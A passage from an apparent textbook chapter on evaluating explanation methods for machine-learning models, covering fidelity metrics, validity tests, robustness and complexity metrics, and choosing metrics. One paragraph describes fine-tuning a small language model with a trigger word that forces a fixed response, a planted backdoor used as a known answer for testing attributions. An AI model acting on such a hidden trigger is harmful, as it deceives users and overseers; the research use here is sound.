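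Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. These are good reasons to choose a reference close to the approval threshold, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The rules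 still leave some freedom, because another official example uses the average of all applicants.

Knowing the use case doesn't settle how to treat interactions between features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The lender must name two factors. The table shows the results of applying four selection rules to the same applicant, model and reference.

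| Selection rule | Factors named | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | late payments, inquiries | 3 and 2.5, against 2 each for history and credit use |
| Largest effect when corrected alone | short history, high credit use | 4 each |
| Highest comprehensiveness | late payments and either short history or high credit use | correcting both removes 7 |
| Lowest sufficiency | late payments, inquiries | these two alone account for 5.5 of the 9.5 |

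The Shapley rule splits the joint effect of 4 between two factors, so neither appears in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4. Ranking factors by their individual effects would instead miss a penalty that either of two bad factors could trigger alone. Correcting only one factor would change nothing, so this rule would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

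The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a single method or require lenders to explain how a factor hurt the application. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes imply different ways of treating interactions, and they leave the choice of assessment and aggregation for future work. A lender can still defend a metric by naming the purpose it serves. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how much an applicant's score would improve if they brought every factor in the notice up to the reference level.

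## Testing whether a fidelity metric measures fidelity

A fidelity metric is valid if its scores reflect how well attributions describe the model's behaviour. A metric can be precise and repeatable without being valid. For example, a metric that scores an attribution by how closely it matches the edges in the image involves no random draws and would rank attribution methods in almost the same order on any large sample set. But it can't measure fidelity, because it never runs the model.

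*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* concludes that researchers can study only a metric's reliability (whether it gives similar results under similar conditions) because the correct attribution is usually unknown, and that reliability does not imply validity. Some researchers have changed the metrics to remove the best-known source of error. Others have tested metrics in special cases where they know at least part of the answer.

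### Unnatural masked inputs

A photograph partly masked in grey may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then drop because the grey patch itself disrupts the prediction, rather than because the patch hides information. In the illustration below, the measured drop is the sum of the two effects.

| Method | Top-ranked pixels | Drop from lost information | Drop from strangeness | Measured drop |
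|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | scattered | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | one solid block | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Method A found the more important pixels, but B gets the better score. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the estimated gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.002 with 10,000 images, so B would come first again in practically every new sample of that size. The strangeness of the masked images would cancel out if it were equal for both methods, but masks of the same size can have very different shapes.

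Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that ordinary removal metrics sometimes score completely random attributions above ones that match a known answer.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes masked inputs familiar to the model by training on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every input in the training, validation and test data.
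2. Replace a fixed share of each input's features with the masking value, starting with the top-ranked ones.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the masked data.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the masked test data. Low accuracy counts in the method's favour, because it suggests that the removed features held the information needed for the task.

Each method needs a new training run for every share of features removed, so comparing five methods at nine shares takes 45 runs, before any repeats.

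Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random ones. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result on three image datasets. With 90% of the features removed, the gradient method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal.

They argue that ROAR is at fault, because the retrained model can use any information left in the data, whether or not the original model used it. If the original model recognises a bird by its beak and ignores its feet, a perfect attribution ranks the beak first. But once ROAR removes the beak, the retrained model can learn to use the feet and remain accurate.

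Negative attributions cause a similar problem. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions remain, even if they are informative. For example, suppose a patch of fur raises the logit for "cat" from 2 to 3 and the logit for "dog" from 0 to 2. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the fur gets a negative attribution for that probability. It then stays in the masked image, where the new model can learn from it.

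Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions, or reversing the test by keeping the top-ranked features and masking the rest. They also fine-tune the existing model instead of fully retraining it. The version that needs the least compute updates only the final classification layer. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of epochs, it is 100 times faster than full retraining.

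To score a method, they plotted accuracy against the share of features masked, once with the top-ranked features kept and once with them removed. The table shows the area between the two curves, and a larger area is better.

| Model and dataset | Gradient method | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
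| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to do best on theoretical grounds, and they treat its lead on the three small datasets as support for their test. This is partly circular, because a metric chosen for favouring Integrated Gradients can't provide evidence that Integrated Gradients is best. When Integrated Gradients did little better than random on the Swin transformer, they attributed the result to the method rather than the test.

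They may be right, since Integrated Gradients is known to miss some features that affect the output. For the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$, with input (1, 1) and reference input (0, 0), it gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. But a surprising result can always mean either a bad method or a bad metric, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

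Zheng and colleagues also object that ROAR's masks can leak information about the class. If a method always highlights the outline of a bird, the masked area is bird-shaped, and the new model can predict the class from that shape. Cai and colleagues' tests also train on masks that depend on the attributions, so they may have the same problem.

### Less detectable removal

Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD in 2022 to prevent this leak by making the masks harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It needs no retraining, so most of the computation goes into filling in the pixels and running the model on the results.

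Cai and colleagues object that most attribution methods measure contributions relative to a reference input, so masking with other values can bias the evaluation. For example, a white pixel in a white wall may contribute a lot relative to a black reference input, but replacing it with the average of its neighbours changes almost nothing. An attribution that is correct for the black reference could therefore get a poor ROAD score. ROAD also failed to make rankings consistent across the Meta-Rank test cases.

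### Fine-tuning with random masks

F-Fidelity, the metric that Zheng and colleagues propose, trains on masks that don't depend on any attribution:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with a random share $\beta$ of their features masked.
2. For each evaluation input, take the $s$ top-ranked features and mask a random selection of them.
3. Repeat step 2 with many random draws and measure how much less often the copy classifies the masked inputs correctly than the original ones. A large drop is good.
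4. Do the same with the features outside the top $s$, for which a small drop is good.

If the input has $d$ features and the user wants to mask a share $\alpha$ of the top $s$, the number masked in step 2 is

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

For an image of 1,024 pixels with $s = 400$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the metric masks 102 pixels instead of 200. This cap keeps the evaluation masks no larger than those used in the copy's training.

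F-Fidelity needs only one fine-tuning run for all attribution methods, so it takes much less compute than ROAR. It still requires the training data, access to the model's weights and many random draws per input.

The main objection is that F-Fidelity computes its scores on a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original. For vision transformers, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 46.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.6% to 38.3% on Tiny ImageNet, so the copies behaved differently. The masks used in training, which fall anywhere in the image, also may not perfectly match those used in evaluation, which concentrate on the features that a method ranks highly.

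### Deliberately degraded attributions

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took attributions from one method and made six versions, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the attributions replaced by noise. They assumed that the correct ranking ran from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking from each of three metrics for a ResNet when top-ranked features are removed.

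| Attributions and dataset | ROAR | Partial removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SmoothGrad-Squared is a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to leaks and to training that may not converge. Partial removal, which masks only some of the top features and does not fine-tune the model, matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so fine-tuning may matter less than masking fewer features. All three metrics recovered the order perfectly when they removed the lowest-ranked features instead.

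A metric that passes this test can detect when noise replaces the signal in an attribution. It may still misrank two different methods, because their masks can differ in shape as well as in quality. A failure is a strong warning about the metric if the original attribution was good. If the original was no better than chance, adding noise would not make it worse, so there would be no correct ranking for the metric to recover.

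### Trivial methods that should rank last

Another test needs no assumption about which established method is good. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics, six of them fidelity metrics, on nine established attribution methods and three reference methods:

- random attributions
- an edge detector
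- a fixed blob in the centre of the image.

The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. No fidelity metric ranked all three reference methods low in every case. With ResNet-50, two metrics that remove top-ranked pixels or patches ranked random attributions well. A third metric, a version of monotonicity, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

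Random attributions may score well on a fidelity metric because masking scattered pixels quickly makes an image look strange. Ranking them highly is clear evidence against the metric, since on average they contain no information about the model.

Scores for the other two reference methods, a central blob and an edge detector, are harder to interpret. Both methods ignore the model, but the blob can cover pixels the model uses, because photographers usually put the subject in the middle, and the edge detector can find important outlines. A high score from a metric that evaluates each attribution separately may therefore be correct on some images.

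A fidelity metric must at least rank random attributions last. A metric that does so can separate attributions that carry some signal from those that carry none, but it may still rank the nine real methods in the wrong order.

### Comparing an attribution with its inverse

A deletion score of 0.40 might be excellent for one image and average for another. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, judge each attribution against its own reversal. They reassign the same values in the opposite order, so that attributions of 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. With higher scores meaning better attributions, the adjusted score is

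$$\text{score of the attribution} - \text{score of its inverse}$$

A positive result suggests that the attribution is better than average for that input, and a result near zero suggests that its order is no better than most others.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on two small tables with 9 and 10 features, where they could score every possible order of the features (3,628,800 orders for the larger table). The adjusted scores centred on zero, as intended. For the larger table, the adjusted scores ranked 85% of pairs of attributions in the same order as the original metric. Subtracting the average score of random attributions matched this only with at least seven random attributions, which requires at least eight runs of the metric per input. Using the inverse requires two.

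The inverse helped much less with fidelity correlation, improving on a single random attribution by only about 0.01. Noise from the metric's random subsets probably hides the difference between the attribution and its inverse.

Deleting the top-ranked features of the inverse attribution is the same as deleting the lowest-ranked features of the original, so the adjusted score is the gap between the least-relevant-first (LeRF) and most-relevant-first (MoRF) scores. If both sets of masked images are equally strange, the subtraction cancels the effect of that strangeness. They may not be equally strange when one set masks a compact object and the other masks its scattered background.

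The adjustment also aims to preserve the original metric's ranking, so it keeps most of that metric's errors. A positive gap means only that the attribution scores better than its inverse under the chosen metric. Using this comparison to test the metric itself requires an attribution that is known to be good. The metric fails the test if the inverse of that attribution scores as well or better.

### Small and large disturbances

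MetaQuantus, the testing framework from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, checks whether a metric ignores small disturbances and reacts to large ones. A small disturbance adds slight noise to the input or to the model's weights without changing the predicted class. A large one changes the prediction. The framework averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

| | After a small disturbance | After a large disturbance |
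|---|---|---|
| Scores | average p-value of a test for any change | one minus that average |
| Order | share of methods that keep their rank on each input | share of scores that get worse |

On ImageNet, deletion in MoRF (most relevant first) order scored 0.70 overall and fidelity correlation scored 0.48. After small disturbances, methods kept their rank about 71% of the time under deletion and 34% under fidelity correlation. The experiment compared three methods, so random shuffling would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average. On single images, fidelity correlation therefore ranked the methods about as consistently as chance.

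If a small disturbance adds only random noise, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric that behaves exactly as it should would then get an overall score of about 0.88, not 1.

An invalid metric can reach that level too. For example, a metric could take the model's confidence in its original prediction and add a fixed bonus to each method so that the methods rank alphabetically. Small disturbances would leave the ranking unchanged, and large ones would lower every score. The metric would get about 0.88, more than any of the ten real metrics on ImageNet.

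A high MetaQuantus score therefore shows that a metric is steady and responsive, but not that it measures fidelity. If the score is low, the metric is too noisy or too unresponsive with its current settings, and more random draws may fix this.

### Decision trees with known explanations

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees. A tree's reasoning is easy to read because it makes each prediction by following a path of yes-or-no questions, each about a single pixel. They trained the trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number based on how many of each shape appeared.

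For each of 2,000 further images, they built a "perfect" explanation that gave weight only to the pixels on the tree's path. The weights came from impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each question. They then scored these explanations with four fidelity metrics, first on images with black backgrounds and then on images with textured ones.

| Metric | Value expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
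|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC on image regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that the best metric is about 30% away from the perfect value, although its mean of 0.79 is 21% below 1. They conclude that current fidelity metrics are too unreliable for real use.

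That conclusion is too strong, because a correct explanation may not reach the expected values. For example, a decision tree might output 1 if two pixels are both white and 0 otherwise. If both are white, masking either one with black lowers the output to 0, and masking the other has no further effect. AOPC is then (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, whichever pixel is masked first. If infidelity is computed by masking each pixel alone and then both together, the best possible attribution gives each pixel 2/3 and still has an infidelity of 0.11.

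Infidelity also requires attributions in the same units as the output. Impurity weights are not in those units, so the huge infidelity values are weak evidence about the metric. Impurity describes the training data as a whole, so even the relative weights may be wrong for a particular image.

The fall in fidelity correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more worrying. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame unnatural inputs. Another possible cause is that masking a background pixel with black changes a textured background but not a black one.

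These results are good reason not to read a score of 0.79 as "79% faithful". They don't show that the metrics misrank methods, because the correct explanation could score 0.79 and every worse one lower. Scoring the correct explanation alongside altered versions would test the ranking. Passing that test would show that a metric can identify the correct explanation of a decision tree, but a decision tree is a much simpler model than a neural network.

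### Neural networks with known mechanisms

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that each performs one known kind of reasoning, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. They test attribution methods by comparing each method's attributions on these networks with a known answer. One could also use the networks to test a fidelity metric, by checking whether the metric ranks the known answer first.

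For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table shows the average squared error of two methods, where lower is better. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in many random orders.

| Task | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Shapley sampling, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley sampling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
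| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.074 |

On each hand-built network, one attribution method clearly performs best. In the trained networks the order reverses on both tasks, but the gaps are small compared with the variation between the five trials. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. Some of the errors may also arise because Lee and colleagues derived the known answers by setting features to a fixed value, usually zero, whereas Shapley values divide the effects of interacting features differently.

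The tests are most convincing when the correct answer is indisputable. In one network, some features had no effect on the predicted probabilities, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them large attributions. The average error was 62.9, and it fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the logits and applied the normalisation described in the original DeepLIFT paper, which showed that the fault lay in the software. A method that fails such a test has a real defect, at least for that kind of reasoning, but passing shows only that the method handled one simple case.

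### Whether known answers transfer to real models

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. The reversals above support this concern, and it applies even more to decision trees, which use single pixels and don't combine them into shapes. But real models also contain cancellation and interactions, so a failure on a simple case is a good reason to look for the same failure in them.

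Planting a known feature in a real model reduces the gap. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. They ranked five attribution methods by the share of attribution each gave to the trigger, and the order was the same for both versions.

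Feature ablation gave the trigger 100% of the attribution in the more reliable version and 8% in the other. Either the method did much worse on the second version or that version also relied on other words, and the test can't show which.

A user could apply the same idea to a fidelity metric:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on images where a small coloured square, placed at random, determines the label.
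2. Confirm that adding or removing the square changes the prediction and that changing the rest of the image does not.
3. Score one attribution that highlights the square, one that highlights the main object and one that is random.

A valid metric should rank the square first. If it doesn't, the user should not rely on it for that architecture, type of data and settings. If it does, the metric can detect one strong feature, but it may still misrank methods when the original model combines many weak, overlapping features.

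## Choosing and combining metrics for several properties

A fidelity metric that passes its validity tests still measures only one property. A bank that sends explanations to loan applicants also needs the explanations to be similar for similar applicants and short enough to read. Other metrics measure these properties, but most of them can give a perfect score to an attribution that contains no information about the model.

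### Formulas for robustness, complexity and randomisation

Max-sensitivity, defined earlier, measures robustness as the largest absolute change in an attribution. Relative input stability compares proportional changes instead:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(f,x')-\Phi(f,x)}{\Phi(f,x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x'-x}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

Here $\Phi(f,x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, and $x'$ is a slightly altered input for which the model's output stays about the same. The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. An attribution that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as much as one that rises from 0.50 to 1.50, so features with almost no attribution can dominate the score.

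The most common complexity metric is entropy:

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

Entropy runs from 0, when one feature has all the attribution, to $\ln d$, when all $d$ features share it equally. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is 10.8. Entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. If 100 pixels share the attribution equally, the score is 4.6 whether they form one patch or are scattered across the image.

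For randomisation, one can compare the attribution for the trained model $f$ with the attribution for a copy $\tilde f$ that has random weights:

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{\Phi(f,x)\cdot\Phi(\tilde f,x)}{\|\Phi(f,x)\|\ \|\Phi(\tilde f,x)\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the attribution barely depends on what the model has learned. In an illustrative report on a credit model, Sarpong and Commey count a similarity below 0.1 as a pass. That threshold suits only attributions with both positive and negative values. Two unrelated heatmaps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, so a method that returns only positive values would fail even if its attributions changed completely.

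### Useless attributions with perfect scores

The table shows the max-sensitivity, entropy and randomisation scores of four attributions for a 224 by 224 image. The best score is 0 in every column, and none of the four attributions contains information about which pixels matter.

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Entropy | Similarity after randomising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every pixel | 0 | 10.8 | 1 |
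| Everything on the centre pixel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New random values on every run | high | 10.5 | about 0 |
| Everything on one pixel, picked by a code computed from the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant map is perfectly robust, and the centre pixel is both perfectly robust and as simple as possible. Random values pass the randomisation test, so the tip in deel-ai's documentation that low similarity scores "indicate faithful explainers" is too strong. In the last attribution, the chosen pixel depends on the model's weights but not on the image. It therefore scores perfectly on all three metrics, and only a fidelity metric would show that it is unfaithful.

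An edge detector can fool a person instead, because its output looks like a reasonable explanation even though it ignores the model.

High fidelity is not enough either. Suppose a model outputs the average brightness of an image. The correct attribution scores each pixel in proportion to its brightness, so the heatmap is a grey copy of the photograph. These scores exactly predict the effect of masking any set of pixels, but their entropy is close to the maximum for most photographs, and nobody could pick out a few pixels as the reason for the output.

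Something close to the constant map turned up in a 2026 study by Schiller and colleagues, who built a framework for evaluating uncertainty attributions. To compute such an attribution, they run a network many times with random neurons or connections switched off, attribute each output, and take the variance of each feature's attribution. The framework has five properties and eight metrics:

| Property | What it requires | Metrics |
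|---|---|---|
| Correctness | removing the top features lowers the uncertainty | feature flipping |
| Consistency | repeated runs agree | cosine similarity and rank correlation between runs |
| Continuity | similar inputs have similar attributions | relative input stability |
| Compactness | few features carry the attribution | entropy |
| Conveyance | uncertainty in a feature appears in its attribution | rank improvement, and agreement with a linear approximation (cosine and rank correlation) |

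Schiller and colleagues took the first four properties from a published list of twelve and added conveyance themselves. They left out the other eight because those need users, depend on the application or are hard to define for uncertainty.

On the wine quality data, with neurons switched off at random, SHAP had the best relative input stability of the five attribution methods. Its other scores show why:

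| Metric | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 4.5 | 25.9 |
| Cosine similarity between runs | 0.964 | 0.979 |
| Rank correlation between runs | 0.005 | 0.967 |
| Entropy (maximum 2.398) | 2.378 | 1.704 |

The entropy of SHAP's attributions is almost at the maximum for 11 features, which means SHAP gave every feature nearly the same uncertainty attribution. Nearly uniform attributions change little relative to their size when the input changes, and they all point in almost the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high. But the order of the features was close to random from one run to the next. A comparison that used only relative input stability, or only cosine similarity, would not have shown this.

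### When localisation is evidence about the method

A localisation score depends on which parts of the image the model uses and on whether the attribution method identifies them correctly. The table shows how well two attributions would match a hand-drawn box around a cow.

| What the model relies on | Correct attribution | Attribution that always highlights the cow |
|---|---|---|
| the cow | good match | good match |
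| the grass | poor match | good match |

If the model relies on the grass rather than the object, localisation metrics give a higher score to an attribution that wrongly highlights the object. Sarpong and Commey write that these metrics conflate agreement with human annotations and agreement with the model. The problem remains when methods are compared on a single model, because a higher score is better only if that model relies on the object.

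Localisation is evidence about the method when something other than the attribution shows what the model relies on. One example is the prediction-changing patch that Gevaert and colleagues pasted into images. If the patch covers $k$ pixels and $m$ of the $k$ top-ranked pixels fall inside it, the score is the overlap divided by the combined area:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{m}{2k-m}$$

Finding half of the patch therefore gives a score of one third. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text that uses planted words, like the trigger words in the previous section.

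Even a planted patch can favour some methods because of the shape of their heatmaps. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP had the best coverage in the study by Gevaert and colleagues, and both highlight large connected areas. This helps when the target is a compact square but may not when the model relies on thin outlines.

Localisation results are evidence about a model when the attribution method has already passed fidelity and validity tests on that model. If attributions from such a method mostly fall outside the lesions doctors marked on a set of scans, the model probably relies on something else in the images.

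### Starting from the claim

The choice of metrics should start from the claim the attribution has to support. Each claim below needs at least one metric for every property it involves.

| Claim | Properties to test |
|---|---|
| "The model relied mainly on these features." | fidelity, randomisation |
| "Similar applicants get similar explanations." | fidelity, robustness |
| "An applicant can read this in a minute." | fidelity, complexity, then a test with users |
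| "The model looks at the lesion." | fidelity, then localisation |

Fidelity appears in every row because the other properties matter little if the attribution is wrong. Those properties need metrics only when the claim involves them. For example, an engineer who feeds attributions into another program may not care about entropy.

Claims about users are the hardest to support with a formula. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with the ratings of 167 people. A counterfactual explanation shows an altered version of an input that the model would classify differently. Each participant rated 12 of 85 explanations on qualities such as plausibility and level of detail. The explanations came from three tabular datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

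Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31). It measures how much closer the altered input lies to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. People preferred fewer and smaller changes on the mushroom dataset, but on the obesity dataset they tended to prefer explanations whose changes covered more of the important features. No metric had a significant correlation on the heart disease dataset.

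Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible sets of the seven metrics. The predictions were mostly worse than guessing the average rating, and adding metrics beyond three or four made them worse still. They conclude that the metrics miss what users value. Another reason for the poor predictions is that each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, so a model with seven metrics had as few as 20 to learn from and could easily overfit. The study had 80% power only for correlations of 0.50 or more, so a very strong link between metrics and ratings is unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

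These results are only indirect evidence about attribution methods, because metrics such as the number of changed features have no direct equivalent for a heatmap. They are still a good reason not to treat low entropy as proof that people will understand an attribution. A claim about users needs a test with users or, within the limits described earlier, with language models as substitutes.

After choosing the metrics, the researcher should fix their settings before seeing any scores. The researcher can use the pilot to check whether a metric runs properly, but shouldn't choose its settings based on which method scores best with them.

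Klein and colleagues partly followed this rule in LATEC, their 2024 benchmark. They finished tuning the metrics before analysing any rankings, but they changed a metric's settings if its scores barely distinguished the methods. Settings that separate methods aren't necessarily valid, because a masking value that produces very strange images can also create large differences in scores.

### Dropping redundant metrics

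Two metrics are redundant if they measure the same property and rank the methods in the same order. Keeping both wastes computation, and averaging them counts the same result twice.

LATEC's six robustness metrics contain about three separate measurements. On images, the three metrics of relative stability ranked the 17 methods almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.995. Max-sensitivity and a similar metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between max-sensitivity and relative input stability was only 0.01. The sixth metric, continuity, had weak negative correlations with both. A plain average of the six metrics therefore gives relative stability half the weight.

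| Method | Max-sensitivity and Lipschitz ranks | Continuity rank | Relative stability ranks | Mean over six metrics | Mean over three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 7, 9 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 12, 8 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Raw attention | 9, 10 | 14 | 2, 2, 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, has the best mean rank over both the six metrics and the three groups, but its lead over the runner-up is about half as large over the groups. Grad-CAM and raw attention are tied over the six metrics and almost three places apart over the three groups. Calling a method "robust" is too vague without naming the metric. In the table, Integrated Gradients is the most robust method by max-sensitivity but one of the less robust by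 relative stability, possibly because many of its attributions are close to zero.

The relevant correlation here is between two metrics' rankings of methods. Gevaert and colleagues instead correlated two metrics' scores across images for each method, then averaged over the methods. This average shows whether the metrics agree about which images have good attributions, but not whether they agree about which methods are better.

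They found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric, and suggested using only one in future comparisons to save computation. But in the CIFAR-10 study by Tomsett and colleagues, dropping either version would have hidden the most important result, the reversal between the two.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Schiller and colleagues found almost no correlation across inputs between their two conveyance metrics, with values between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data. They conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of conveyance. But both metrics clearly separated SHAP and LIME from the other three methods:

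| Conveyance metric (higher is better) | SHAP | LIME | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank improvement | −0.50 | −2.01 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with the linear approximation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.69 to 0.90 |

Either metric would have led to the same shortlist on this dataset.

It is safer to drop a metric only when another metric for the same property duplicates it. Metrics for different properties may rank existing methods alike but rank a new one differently. For example, robustness and fidelity metrics might give the same ranking of ten ordinary methods, but a constant map would score poorly only on fidelity.

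### The advice to prefer high alpha and low correlation

In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues proposed choosing metrics with a pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they ran every metric on 64 images and discarded the metrics with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3. From the rest, they chose metrics that had low correlations with each other. A comparison needs fewer images when a metric's alpha is high, and metrics with low correlations are less redundant.

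An invalid metric can do very well on both criteria. The edge-matching metric from the previous section would have a high alpha and probably low correlations with fidelity metrics. The procedure would therefore keep it and might discard a valid but noisy fidelity metric.

Using more inputs can compensate for a low alpha but not for a lack of validity. By the reliability formula given earlier, a metric with an alpha of 0.10 needs only 126 more inputs than one with an alpha of 0.30 to reach a reliability of 0.95. Applying the cutoff avoids the extra inputs but may discard the only metric that measures the intended property.

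Metrics can agree with one another without being valid, and LATEC's complexity metrics are an example. Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On images, the complexity metrics did so in every case, the fidelity metrics in 44% of cases and the robustness metrics in 40%. But all three complexity metrics ignore pixel position. They rank Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than LRP's scattered pixels, and Klein and colleagues doubt that people would agree.

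Removing correlated metrics also discards evidence of their validity. When two metrics with different designs agree about the methods, that is some evidence that both measure the intended property. Alpha and correlation are more useful later, for choosing among metrics that measure the same property and have passed the same validity tests.

### Methods that no other method beats everywhere

The simplest way to combine results is to report each property separately and remove every method that another method beats on all of them. This requires no weights and leaves a shortlist of the methods that could be the best choice for someone.

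LATEC is large enough to show how well this works, with 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and model, each evaluated on 50 inputs. Klein and colleagues grouped the 20 metrics into 11 for fidelity, six for robustness and three for complexity. The table shows mean ranks on images, on a scale from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

| Method | Fidelity | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
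| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

Ten of the 17 methods remain, including every method in the table except LIME. If the three rankings were random and unrelated, about seven would remain, so the properties conflict slightly more than expected by chance. The conflict is clearest for Expected Gradients, which has the best robustness and the worst complexity.

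A shortlist of ten methods isn't much help, but it gets shorter when the claim involves fewer properties. If the complexity metrics are left out because they ignore position, only DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients remain. Expected Gradients has better fidelity and robustness than all 15 eliminated methods.

A method can be removed from the list because of its settings. In LATEC, LIME and KernelSHAP had to estimate the importance of roughly 200 patches from only ten perturbed copies of each image. Patel, by comparison, used 5,000 perturbed copies for LIME on tabular income data. LATEC therefore provides little evidence for Klein and colleagues' advice to avoid these two methods on images.

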